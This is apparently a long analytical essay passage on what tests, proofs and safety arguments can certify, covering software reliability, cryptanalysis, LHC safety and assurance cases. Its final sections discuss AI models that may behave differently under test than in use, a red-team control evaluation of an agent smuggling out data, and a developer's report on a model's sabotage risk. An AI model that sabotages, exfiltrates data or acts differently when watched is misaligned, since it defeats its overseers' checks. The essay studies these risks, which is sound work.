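On Dawid and colleagues' argument, the month should have made them somewhat more confident that the list was complete. If they started at 0.5 and judged their abilities as in the table, they should have ended at 0.63. The software fault was there all along, which is consistent with a probability of 0.63. Stanford would have told them to ask how often people like them had missed something in the past. If such people usually had, they should have started much lower than 0.5, and the month would have made little difference.

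Both sides therefore need a track record, and Dawid and colleagues propose to draw theirs from earlier theories in the same research programme. If those theories had no known rivals and their predictions came true, there were probably few alternatives in that area, and scientists can use this as a prior for the next theory. Stanford's induction uses cases in which scientists knew of no rivals and were later surprised by one. A research programme can have cases of both kinds, so the disagreement is largely about which earlier cases resemble the present one.

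A hospital group can use its own record to judge whether a new list of failure modes is likely to be complete. Suppose its engineers have drawn up twenty such lists over the years, each time searching until they could think of nothing more, and something unlisted went wrong within five years in fifteen cases. Laplace's rule then gives a probability of 16/22, or 0.73, that the same will happen with the new list. If it had happened in only two cases, the probability would be 3/22, or 0.14. In either case, the probability that the list is incomplete should be at least as high, since a missing failure mode may take longer than five years to appear. These figures already take a fruitless search into account, because the engineers also searched hard before finishing each earlier list. The board should therefore not raise its confidence again because the month's search found nothing more.

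If a team has no such history, the board could give the engineers another hospital's plan, ask them to list its failure modes, and compare their list with what went wrong there. If they named eight of the ten failures, they would have some basis for the 0.8 in the table. That figure would still be optimistic for their own plan, because the ten include only failures that someone has already found.

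## What tests can certify

If the lights stay off during a trial, the engineers learn that there is a fault, even if it is one nobody has thought of, but it is less clear what they learn if the lights come on. In the best-known warning on this point, the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra said that testing can show that a program has bugs, but never that it has none.

### Testing every case

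Dijkstra (1970), in *Notes on Structured Programming*, reached this conclusion by considering a circuit in his university's computer that multiplied pairs of 27-bit whole numbers. There are 2⁵⁴ such pairs, or about 18 quadrillion. Each multiplication took some tens of microseconds, so testing every pair would have taken more than 10,000 years. The circuit would multiply only a tiny fraction of the pairs in its lifetime, but nobody could know in advance which ones, so its users needed it to be right for all of them.

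Dijkstra was writing about a mechanism that the tester treats as a black box, checking its outputs without using any knowledge of what is inside. This condition is easy to miss when the remark is quoted alone. Under it, the remark holds unless the tester can try every input, because a fault may affect only the untried ones. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that testing every input of a function with finitely many inputs proves the function correct, and that testing every input in a limited range proves it correct for that range. For example, there are about 7.3 million dates within 10,000 years of today, and a computer can run through them quickly.

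Computers are now fast enough to test even Dijkstra's multiplier on every possible input. At a billion multiplications a second, all 2⁵⁴ cases would take about seven months. But a multiplier for 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible input pairs, which would take about 10²² years at the same speed, so a finite set of cases can still be far too large to test.

Even a complete test proves correctness only if the output depends only on the inputs tried. A circuit that multiplies correctly when cold might give wrong answers when hot, and Dijkstra noted that circuits wear out. The hospital's technician had the same problem after trying all twelve combinations of switch and generator settings, because the result might also depend on the age of the software or the length of the outage.

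Dijkstra's solution was to stop treating the mechanism as a black box. In *On the reliability of programs*, he proposed using a program's structure to show that if certain cases work, all the others must too. He hoped that for software this reasoning could eventually reduce the number of test cases to zero. The problem was urgent for large programs because every part has to be right. If a program has 1,000 components, each with an independent 0.999 chance of being correct, the whole program has only about a 0.37 chance of being correct.

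### The rule of three

Most testers can try only a sample of cases, but a sample can still limit how often a system fails. Suppose each start of the hospital's backup system fails with the same unknown probability p, independently of the others. The probability that n starts all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the failure rate at which a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance, set

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

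and take logarithms:

n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This result is called the rule of three. After n independent trials without a failure, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence. For the hospital's 1,000 clean trials, the bound is 0.003, or three failures in 1,000 starts. One failure would have raised the bound to about 0.0047.

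The 95 per cent describes the method. Whatever the true failure rate is, an engineer who follows the rule has at most about a 5 per cent chance of getting a clean record and setting the bound too low. To turn this into a probability that the hospital's failure rate is below 0.003, the engineer needs a prior. Laplace's uniform prior gives almost the same figure, 0.95, but other priors give different ones.

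Halving the bound takes twice as many trials, and no number of trials brings it to zero. In Mayo's terms, the 1,000 trials are a fairly severe test of the claim that the system fails in fewer than three starts per 1,000, but a very weak test of the claim that it never fails.

### One failure in a billion hours

For a system that runs continuously, the tester can count hours instead of trials. After T hours without a failure, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/T per hour. A common target for critical equipment in civil aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Showing this with the same confidence would take about 3 billion hours of failure-free running, or about 340,000 years.

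The target is less extreme than it sounds. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite a calculation that a system that just met it would still have about a 0.1 probability of failing at least once across a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many such systems. The official requirement excluded software faults, but Littlewood and Strigini thought it unreasonable to exempt software where engineers otherwise quantify risk.

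Running many copies at once shortens the wait, but not by enough. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a target ten times stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. If a system only just met this target, testers with one copy would wait 1.14 million years on average to see a failure. With 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years, and Butler and Finelli thought testers could rarely afford more than ten.

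Another approach is to repair each fault as it appears and extrapolate from the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment. As programmers removed the first six bugs from one program, its probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years. Even in the quickest of the six programs, finding the last bug would take 45,000 years.

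Littlewood and Strigini explain that the later repairs take so long because faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first. The remaining ones are harder to find, and removing them improves the program less. In one command and control system, nearly twelve times as much testing increased the average time between failures less than fourfold. In some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and engineers can rule that out only by running the program for a long time again.

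Two separately written programs, run side by side, will fail together in only one hour out of ten billion if each fails in one hour out of 100,000 and their failures are independent. Butler and Finelli argue that no experiment can establish independence at such low rates, because testers would have to wait too long to see whether joint failures were more common than expected. Experiments with separately written programs also gave them reason to doubt that the failures are independent. Different programmers can overlook the same thing, like the technicians who all looked at the spring through the same gap.

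Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for a system that rarely receives inputs but is quick to test. The table gives the expected time to see one failure in a system that just meets their target, if each test takes a tenth of a second.

| How often the system receives an input in use | Expected test time |
|---|---|
| Ten times a second | 1.14 million years |
| Once a minute | 1,900 years |
| Once an hour | 32 years |
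| Once a day | 1.3 years |
| Once a month | 16 days |

Flight controls receive ten or more inputs a second, so the exception does not apply to them. The software that starts the hospital's generators may have to act only a few times a year, so a technician could simulate many years of power cuts in a day. But Butler and Finelli warn that systems that receive inputs infrequently usually take longer to process each one, and somebody has to check each answer.

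Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, returned to the problem about twenty years later. They thought their basic message still held, but denied having set a fixed numerical limit on what testing could show, as some readers thought they had. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing is practical. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, so the main doubts were now whether the simulation was accurate and whether the program that checked the answers was correct. Requirements had also risen. The protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor had needed a failure probability of 10⁻⁷ each time it was called upon, while the one for a proposed new British reactor needed 10⁻⁹. By the rule of three, this raises the number of failure-free trials required from 30 million to 3 billion.

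### Adding evidence from before the test

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it. They may have kept the design simple or checked the code line by line. A Bayesian can include this evidence in a prior, but few engineers could honestly specify a probability for every possible failure rate. Conservative Bayesian inference doesn't require a complete prior. As *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) explains, the assessor states only a few beliefs, considers every prior consistent with them, and reports the result from the least favourable one.

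Suppose the hospital's engineers commit themselves only to a probability q that the system will never fail in trials of this kind. If it can fail, call its failure rate x. After n clean trials, the probability that the next m also succeed is

[q + (1 − q)(1 − x)ⁿ⁺ᵐ] / [q + (1 − q)(1 − x)ⁿ]

The worst case is the x that makes this smallest. It lies between the extremes, because the clean record is strong evidence against a very high x, and a very low x is unlikely to cause a failure in the next m trials. After 1,000 clean trials, the guaranteed minimum is as follows.

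| Prior probability that the system never fails | Next 1,000 trials all succeed | Next 10,000 all succeed | Next million all succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.90 |

Jeffreys's prior, which also starts at 0.5, gave 0.999 for the next million. The whole difference arises because he spread the remaining probability evenly over the other failure rates, an assumption the conservative method omits.

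The least favourable failure rate depends on how many future trials are being predicted. With q at 0.5, it is about one in 1,100 for the next thousand trials and about one in 130,000 for the next million. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) notes that different predictions have different worst-case priors, so no single prior gives all the minimums in a row of the table. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends the method to tests that may not be independent, whereas the rule of three assumes independence.

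This is a good reply to the claim that years of clean testing are worth little because they fall short of 340,000 years. An assessor who starts with a justified prior of 0.9 can give useful assurance about a future period as long as the test. But in the last column the minimum is hardly higher than q, so for long periods the assurance comes almost entirely from the prior, which someone has to justify.

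Littlewood and Strigini describe good development practice and the search for bugs as evidence for a "probability of perfection", which is the kind of belief q expresses. They also found it astonishing that people who rely on IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related systems, had not agreed on how reliable a system is likely to be if its developers follow the recommended practices. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest safety level, but also notes that very high reliability is difficult to demonstrate that way. Strigini (2025) adds in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* that the expensive analyses behind claims of very improbable accidents are often wrong, even when done in good faith. A hospital should therefore be cautious about starting at 0.9 on the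 grounds that its supplier followed a standard.

### Faults outside the sample

The rule of three applies even to faults that nobody has described. If a fault that no engineer has imagined makes more than three starts in 1,000 fail under the conditions of the trials, the 1,000 trials had at least a 95 per cent chance of revealing it. This partly solves the problem of not knowing how likely a search is to detect an unimagined fault, because the engineers know the minimum chance for any fault that causes failures this often in those conditions.

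The trials reveal nothing about faults that those conditions would never trigger. Suppose every trial lasted an hour, and a software fault locks the controllers after six hours. If one real outage in fifty lasts longer than six hours, the overall failure rate could be as high as

0.98 × 0.003 + 0.02 × 1 ≈ 0.023

which is nearly eight times the bound. A million more one-hour trials would shrink the first term almost to nothing and leave the second at 0.02.

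The bound applies to real outages only if the engineers draw their trials at random from the conditions of real outages, including long outages and outages during floods. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that in 1993 nobody knew how to use results from one environment to predict reliability in another. A bound also stops applying when the system changes, for example through a software update, unless the engineers have reason to think the change made no relevant difference.

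Some environments are too open to sample properly. *Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) discusses a car that decides for itself when to brake in an emergency. Its designers cannot fully specify the traffic it will meet, which changes over time and includes conditions nobody has encountered. Test drives can put an upper bound on the failure rate on roads like those the car has already driven, but not on next year's roads, because nobody can take a random sample of them.

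Somebody must also recognise a failure when it happens. If the lights come on but a refrigerator full of medicines stays off, a technician who checks only the lights will record a success. A thousand such records would bound how often the lights fail, but the medicines could spoil every time.

### Tests of AI models

The same limits apply to evaluations of AI language models. Success on a task shows that a model can do it, just as one white raven shows that there are white ravens. But a model that refuses to give instructions for making a poison, or gets them wrong, may still be able to give correct ones if asked better or more often. A pass on a safety test may therefore reflect weak testing, and it is even weaker evidence if the model behaves differently in tests than in use.

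*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) notes that evaluations typically use hundreds to thousands of queries, while models in use handle billions a day. If 1,000 test answers are all harmless, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of about 3,000 harmful answers per million.

Jones and colleagues extracted more information from each query by measuring its elicitation probability, the chance that it produces a harmful answer. A model's answers vary from one try to the next, so a query that produces a refusal once may still have a small chance of producing a harmful answer on another try. They found that the logarithm of the largest elicitation probability tends to follow a power law as the number of queries grows. Suppose the worst query in 100 has a 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) chance of eliciting the behaviour, and the worst in 1,000 has a 1 in 100 (10⁻²) chance.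 The exponent has halved, so the method predicts that it will keep halving with each tenfold increase in queries. The worst query in 10,000 would then have a 1 in 10 chance, and the worst in 100,000 a chance of about 1 in 3. A tester who asked each of the first 1,000 queries once might well not have seen the behaviour at all.

To check the method, the researchers generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, made forecasts from small subsets and compared them with results from the larger sets. Forecasts of the worst of 90,000 queries, made from 900, were within a factor of ten of the true probability 86 per cent of the time. Underestimates are the more dangerous errors because they give developers false confidence. Across tests of this kind, the method underestimated the probability 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler statistical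 model.

They also found that the total risk can be high even when no single query is dangerous. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of eliciting a harmful answer, there is a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one.

In another experiment, Jones and colleagues varied a developer's standing instructions to a model and asked it multiple-choice questions in which one option was bad, such as seeking more power. When none of the instructions in the small sample had made the model favour the bad option, the forecast of that option's highest probability in the larger set was off by 0.14 on average. They caution that answers to such questions may not reflect how a model behaves in more open-ended situations.

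The forecasts cover more queries than were tested, but they assume that future queries will be of the same kind. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may adapt and that people may use a model in new settings. They also had to define each behaviour in advance to measure its probability. With their method, a developer can estimate the risk of a defined behaviour that has never appeared. This is an advance on counting passed tests, but the method can't forecast a behaviour that nobody has thought to measure.

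Testers can instead search deliberately for inputs that produce a bad result. Jones and colleagues point out that such a search may find failures too rare to matter in practice, and may miss others because the testers look in the wrong place. The method is therefore good for showing that a fault exists but less useful for estimating how often it will occur.

A model can also have an ability without using it reliably. *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The prompts came in groups of four close variants. The best five models got 96 to 98 per cent right on a single try, and reached 100 per cent when one success in several tries was enough. Their average fell to 86 per cent when they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and variants.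 Across all 18 models, scores were 8 to 80 percentage points lower when consistent success was required than when one success was enough.

The claim that a model succeeds on at least one try is existential, while the claim that it succeeds on every try is universal. A high score for succeeding at least once therefore gives little assurance to a hospital that wants a model to read every label correctly. If a model reads each label correctly with an independent probability of 0.97, it has only a 54 per cent chance of reading twenty in a row correctly.

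Kelly and colleagues deliberately built the exam from prompts that at least one of five models had failed in four attempts, so the 86 per cent does not estimate how consistent these models are in everyday use. Of the wrong answers, 73 per cent involved visual perception, so a text-only test would have missed most of them, however many prompts it contained.

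## What proofs and safety arguments can certify

A tester learns only about the cases somebody tries, or about cases like them. A proof can cover infinitely many cases at once, so it can establish a "there is no" statement that observation can never verify. For example, we can prove that no even number above 2 is prime without checking each one, because all of them are by definition divisible by 2, and a prime is divisible only by 1 and itself.

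Engineers can reason in the same way about a machine once they have described it mathematically. The hospital must never connect its generators to the building while the grid is still connected, because current could flow back into the street and kill someone repairing a cable. Suppose the transfer switch has one contact for the grid and one for the generators. The controller starts with only the grid contact closed, moves one contact at a time, and closes a contact only if the other is open. Opening a contact cannot leave both closed, and neither can closing one, because the other is already open. So no sequence of commands, however long, leaves both contacts closed.

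But a large current can weld a real contact shut. If the controller signals a welded grid contact to open, it then treats that contact as open and closes the other one. The proof is valid, but it uses a model in which contacts always move as commanded. To apply the theorem to the building, the engineers must also assume that the model leaves out nothing relevant about the switch. This is the same completeness claim as before, applied to a model instead of a list. The engineers can add welded contacts and a sensor that detects them to the model, then prove a new theorem, but they will need a similar assumption about the sensor.

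Software can remove most of the doubt about the proof itself. *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (Saarinen, 2026) describes Lean, a programming language with a carefully written logical core that checks every step. Such checking matters in cryptography, where some papers now have 50-page proof appendices that reviewers did not have to read. A checked proof shows that the theorem follows from the definitions, but the engineers still have to check that the definitions match the switch.

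### DFC and the attacks outside its proof

In 1997 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began a public competition for a new standard cipher, a method of scrambling data with a secret key. One of the fifteen candidates, a French cipher called DFC, came with a proof of security. Nechvatal, Barker and colleagues (1999) explain in *Status Report on the First Round* that the proof showed only that one component made DFC secure against some forms of attack, under a certain mathematical model.

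One of these was differential cryptanalysis, in which the attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and looks for a pattern in how the encrypted versions differ. The proof showed that, averaged over all keys, no particular output difference was likely enough to help an attacker who had picked it in advance.

An average over secret keys can hide a pattern that is fixed for each key. A toy version of the component, which works with remainders on division by 7, turns a number x into k₁x + k₂, where k₁ (from 1 to 6) and k₂ are secret. Two inputs that differ by 2 give outputs that differ by 2k₁, whatever x and k₂ are. An attacker who has to name the output difference in advance will be right for only one of the six values of k₁. But if k₁ is 3, the difference is 6 for every such pair, and an attacker who looks at a few pairs first will notice.

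Knudsen and Rijmen (1999) raised this objection in *On the Decorrelated Fast Cipher (DFC) and Its Theory*. They accepted the proof for an attacker who chooses both differences before seeing any scrambled text, but thought this restriction was unrealistic. They also built a simplified DFC without some of the parts the proof did not use. The same proof applied to the simplified version, yet in a single round of scrambling its most common output difference had an average probability of 3/8. They concluded that if DFC resists differential attacks, it does so because of elements unrelated to the proof.

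Their own attack worked on a version with six of DFC's eight rounds but did not break the full cipher. NIST did not think the attack serious enough to disqualify DFC, but dropped the cipher because of its overall profile. The designers later published a revised version, and Granboulan, Nguyen and colleagues mention in *DFCv2* a further weakness found by the cryptographer Don Coppersmith.

A related cipher, COCONUT98, did worse. Serge Vaudenay, who developed the theory behind both ciphers, had proved it secure against basic differential attacks, but David Wagner broke it with a "boomerang attack" that the model did not cover. In *Resistance Against General Iterated Attacks*, Vaudenay warns that such proofs concern certain attacks in a sharply defined model and "must not be blindly trusted". Knudsen and Kaisa Nyberg had designed ciphers with proofs against the two best-known kinds of attack,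 and Knudsen later helped to break one with another kind.

DFC's designers conceded that a cipher of this type has to be secure without the proven component, but argued that the proof adds a level of security. This is reasonable. If the hospital's engineers prove that one failure mode cannot occur under stated conditions, they can stop looking for it under those conditions, but they learn nothing about whether the rest of their list of failure modes is complete.

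### HAWK and the ability of its reviewers

Many cryptographic proofs show that anyone who could break a scheme could also solve some mathematical problem, which the designers assume is hard. That assumption is another "there is no" statement, since it denies that a fast method of solving the problem exists. Nobody has proved it for the problems in common use, so the main evidence is that capable people have looked for a fast method and failed to find one.

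HAWK was a digital signature scheme, a way to prove who sent a message, and a candidate in a NIST competition for schemes that would resist quantum computers. Its security depended on the assumption that a certain problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, is hard to solve. According to Saarinen, HAWK's proofs became more rigorous over the years while this assumption became less clean. NIST admitted HAWK to the third round in May 2026 and asked for more analysis of the assumption.

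HAWK had survived two years of expert review by July 2026, when Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found a serious weakness in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. The one researcher who worked with the model mostly managed the project and was not an expert on lattices. The model discovered an efficient way to find a certain hidden symmetry. Earlier work had shown that this would help an attacker, but not whether it was possible.

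Straznickas and Weis (2026), in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, calculate that their attack reduces the number of operations needed to recover a HAWK-512 key from 2¹⁵⁰ to 2¹⁰⁸, a factor of about four trillion. That many operations is still far beyond any computer, but they recovered a key for the smallest version, HAWK-256, in a few hours on one server. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme on 29 July, the day after the announcement.

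How much the two years of review should have reassured anyone depends on how likely the reviewers were to find a weakness if there was one. Suppose someone began with a 0.5 probability that HAWK had a weakness of this size. The reviewers' failure to find one lowers that probability to 0.09 if they had a 0.9 chance of finding it, but only to 0.41 if they had a 0.3 chance. One miss is not enough to establish which figure was closer to the truth. But Saarinen points out that HAWK's designers already knew most of the ingredients of the attack, so a need for mathematics from a distant field does not explain why the reviewers missed it.

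When a scheme survives a search for flaws, that is therefore evidence for it only in proportion to the skill and effort of the people or machines that searched. When a much better searcher arrives, the older evidence still counts, but every scheme that only weaker searchers have examined is open to question again.

A failed search is weak evidence if the searcher hardly tried, even if it was very capable. In a second project, Anthropic asked Claude to improve on known attacks on AES, the cipher that won the competition DFC lost. Claude at first reported that there was nothing easy to find, and anyone who had stopped there would have had only this kind of weak evidence. After a researcher told it several times to look for something new, it found a way to make the best attack on a weakened, seven-round version of AES 200 to 800 times faster. The full cipher has ten rounds and remains unbroken.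 In the HAWK project, too, one copy of the model rejected the crucial idea as infeasible before another showed how to use it.

Testing a searcher on many other schemes is one way to estimate its ability. The Hacker News (2026) reports that on CryptanalysisBench, a set of 191 such tasks, five AI models broke between 65 and 86 per cent of the easier schemes and between six and twelve of the full-strength ones. If these models failed to break a new scheme, that would be fairly strong evidence of its security if it resembled the easier schemes, but weaker evidence if it resembled the full-strength ones.

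An argument that a weakness exists can also be wrong. In June 2026 another group published an attack that would have broken HAWK far more thoroughly if four plausible assumptions held. Saarinen programmed much of the attack in about two days with the help of AI models. At a small size, 17 of 2,467 attempts succeeded. At twice that size, none of 51 did, and a quantity that governs the chance of success grew from 242 to 87,330. He traced the failure to the fourth assumption.

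### The chance that a safety argument is flawed

The same possibility of error affects arguments that something is safe. Before the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) started up near Geneva in 2008, critics feared that its particle collisions might create a black hole or some other object that would destroy the Earth. Physicists replied that this could not happen. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, asked how much such a reply can establish, given that any argument may contain a mistake. With X for "the disaster happens" and A for "the argument is sound", the probability of disaster is

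P(X) = P(X | A)P(A) + P(X | ¬A)P(¬A)

A safety report supplies only P(X | A), the probability of disaster if its own argument is sound. Suppose this is one in a billion. Suppose also that the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed the disaster has a one in a thousand chance of happening. Then

P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

or one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. With the same two guesses about flaws, other reports would fare as follows.

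| Probability of disaster in the report | Overall probability |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.01 |
| 1 in a million | 0.000002 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.000001 |
| 0 | 0.000001 |

Once the report's figure is well below one in a million, lowering it further makes no practical difference to the overall probability. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Michelangelo Mangano, one of the physicists involved, cited probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk. A figure of 10⁻¹⁵ would have given the same overall probability.

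Ord and colleagues based their guess about flaws partly on the record of retractions. One analysis of medical journals estimated that between 0.1 and 1 per cent of papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Physics may do better, but it has had serious failures. In 1954 an American nuclear test, Castle Bravo, yielded 15 megatons when its designers expected 4 to 8. Although they understood the theory and knew that the stakes were high, they had overlooked a reaction involving lithium-7 that supplied most of the energy.

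A closer example is the safety case for an earlier collider, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York State. It relied partly on the fact that natural collisions had not destroyed the Earth or the stars we can see. In 2005, after the machine had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a gap in this reasoning. Even if such disasters were common, anyone alive to consider the question would be on a planet that had escaped. They repaired the argument and still found a risk below one in a trillion per year, but nobody involved in the original safety report had noticed the problem.

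The hardest term to estimate is P(X | ¬A), the probability of disaster if the argument is flawed. It is an average over mistakes that nobody has identified, so it raises the same difficulty as the catch-all hypothesis. For illustration, Ord and colleagues assumed a limit of 1,000 expected deaths and a one in 10,000 chance that the LHC argument was flawed. P(X | ¬A) would then have to be below 0.15 per cent, and they saw no argument that it was. They concluded that the safety report should not be the final assessment of the LHC's safety.

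In *Unknown unknowns*, a column in *Physics World*, Crease (2016) calls it a fallacy to cite unknown unknowns as a reason for closing colliders. He argues that only probabilities based on sound principles and observed frequencies are a reliable guide to action. This argument works well against someone who merely says that anything might happen, but less well against Ord and colleagues, who base part of their estimate on how often scientific arguments have failed. His objection does have force against their figure for P(X | ¬A), the probability of catastrophe if the safety argument is unsound, because no such record supports it.

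### What cosmic rays add

The physicists' best evidence did not depend on listing the possible dangers. Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have always collided with the Earth. In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) estimate that more than 3 × 10²² of them have struck with at least the energy of an LHC collision, equivalent to about 100,000 times the LHC's whole planned programme. The Sun has undergone the equivalent of about a billion such programmes, and the visible universe undergoes some 30 trillion every second. If collisions at this energy destroyed planets or stars, astronomers would see the results, whether or not any physicist had thought of the mechanism. Ellis and colleagues say their method would extend to exotic phenomena that might cause concern in future.

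They acknowledge a weak point in the comparison. Anything a cosmic ray creates is moving very fast and may pass through the Earth, whereas two beams that meet head-on can create slower objects, which might stay. The evidence covers dangers no one has described only if no difference between the two kinds of collision matters, which is again a claim that nothing relevant is missing.

*Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (Giddings and Mangano, 2008) addressed this difference for black holes. Physicists expected any tiny black hole to evaporate almost at once, but the paper considered what would happen if it did not. A black hole made in such a collision would usually start with an electric charge. It would probably keep that charge if it failed to evaporate, because losing the charge would require a process much like evaporation. Charged black holes made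 by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth or the Sun long ago, with no visible effect.

Giddings and Mangano then supposed that the black hole lost its charge anyway. The outcome then depends on the distance below which gravity behaves unusually in the theories that allow such objects. If it is under about 20 nanometres, a black hole would take longer than the Sun's remaining lifetime to consume the Earth. If it is over about 1.5 nanometres, cosmic rays would have made black holes that destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars, very dense stars that astronomers know have lasted a billion years or more. The two ranges overlap, so they leave no dangerous value. Wherever they were uncertain, Giddings and Mangano chose the assumption least favourable to safety.

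Ord and colleagues praised this structure because each argument covers some of the cases in which the previous one fails. If three arguments each had a one in a hundred chance of being flawed, and the flaws were independent, the chance that all three were flawed would be one in a million. Outside review also helps. CERN, the laboratory that runs the LHC, says a committee of 20 independent scientists reviewed the safety report, five of them in detail, and unanimously agreed with it.

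*The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal study of the dispute, notes that the official report went further than Giddings and Mangano by saying that black holes from the LHC presented "no conceivable danger". Taken literally, that phrase covers only dangers that somebody can conceive of. The cosmic-ray evidence supports a less absolute conclusion, but one that also covers dangers nobody can conceive of.

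### Assurance cases

Engineers who have to justify a whole system usually combine proofs, tests and expert judgement in an assurance case, or a safety case if the claim is about safety. *Software Assurance Using Structured Assurance Case Models* (Rhodes, Boland and colleagues, 2010) describes it as a structure of claims, arguments and evidence. The main claim rests on narrower claims, which rest on still narrower ones, down to claims supported directly by evidence such as a test result.

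The hospital's main claim might be that the operating theatres will have power throughout any outage of up to three days. Thirteen claims would support it, each that the hospital has dealt with one failure mode on the list. All thirteen could be true and the main claim false, because it follows from them only if there is no fourteenth failure mode. Rhodes and colleagues think the structure can help people find gaps between claims and evidence. They list as an unsolved problem the question of how much evidence is enough, and expect that expert opinion will often decide it.

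Leong, Kelly and Alexander (2017), in *Incorporating Epistemic Uncertainty into the Safety Assurance of Socio-Technical Systems*, find that standard methods for drawing up the list tend to ignore unknown uncertainties. They imagine a meeting before a test flight at which a junior engineer wonders whether the pilot will have too much to do, but is unsure whether it matters and keeps quiet. To bring out such worries, they compiled a checklist of possible causes from more than 30 safety-related topics, from fatigue to corrosion. They say they cannot claim it is complete, and warn against relying on it too heavily.

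John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein, of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, proposed building the case by eliminating doubts, a method called eliminative argumentation. Engineers list reasons why a claim might be false, why the evidence might be unreliable, and why the conclusion might not follow even if the evidence is good. Their confidence grows as they eliminate these "defeaters". For example, a light will come on when someone presses the switch unless the bulb is defective, the power is off or the switch is not connected. Eliminating all three supports the claim, but the light may fail for some other reason, which is a defeater for the inference itself.

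The method thus explicitly records the possibility of an overlooked hazard as one more doubt to eliminate. The engineers can offer evidence against it, such as a thorough hazard analysis by experienced people, but this evidence is a search that found nothing more, with all the usual limits. Counting defeaters does not help much, because a team that has eliminated three out of three looks better than one that has eliminated nine out of ten, though the second team may have thought harder.

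Assurance 2.0, which Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby have developed since 2020, has a stricter standard of reasoning. Wherever possible, the narrower claims should logically imply the broader one. An argument that divides a claim into parts therefore needs a justified "side-claim" that the parts cover the whole. For the hospital, the side-claim would be that there are no failure modes beyond the thirteen. Reviewers look for defeaters, record how the engineers answered them, and accept the case only when they judge that no credible new information would change the decision. They may leave minor doubts open if they record them and consider the risk small.

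The word "credible" in this standard leaves unlisted doubts to the reviewers' judgement. They can judge that they have answered every credible doubt they know of, but they can only estimate whether an unknown one would have changed their minds. People who had made similar judgements about HAWK would have been wrong. The practical advantage of Assurance 2.0 is that a reviewer who disagrees that thirteen is the full number can see exactly which claim to dispute.

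### Safety cases for AI

The side-claim is harder to defend for AI systems. Rueß and Burton describe "semantic gaps" between what people intend a system to do and what they manage to specify, which arise partly because nobody can foresee all the conditions the system will operate in. These gaps reduce confidence that a safety case reflects how safe the system is.

One response is to claim less, for instance by arguing only that an AI system is safe from a particular danger. In January 2025 Tomek Korbak and colleagues, from the UK government's AI safety institute and the research group Redwood Research, published a sketch of a safety case for an AI agent used inside the company that developed it. It addresses only the danger that the agent might smuggle out sensitive data. A "red team" deliberately builds versions of the agent that try to do this in a test environment, and the developers check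 whether their safeguards stop them. The argument also needs three further claims: that the red team drew out the agent's full ability, that the safeguards will work at least as well in real use as in the tests, and that the developers extrapolate cautiously from the results.

Because the case covers only one danger, nobody has to defend a complete list of dangers. The list of ways to smuggle out data is still open-ended, and the argument relies on the red team to find the ones that matter. The red team is in the same position as HAWK's reviewers, but its job is harder because the agent may be better at the task than its members are. Another sketch from the same institute, by Marie Buhl and colleagues, includes the claim that the system will work in a setting that tolerates some errors. This allows for a few mistakes that nobody predicted, provided that no single one is disastrous.

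Developers can also look for safety arguments that cover dangers they have not listed. In October 2025 Claude's developer published a pilot report on the risk that its Claude Opus 4 model would sabotage the company's work or otherwise contribute to a catastrophe, and rated the risk very low but not completely negligible. The report argues that the model probably has no consistent dangerous goals and could not reliably carry out complex sabotage without being caught. If this is right, it counts against unlisted forms of sabotage as well as listed ones, much as the cosmic-ray evidence counts against undescribed particles. The report does not treat these general reasons as sufficient, and also examines the most likely routes to sabotage one by one.

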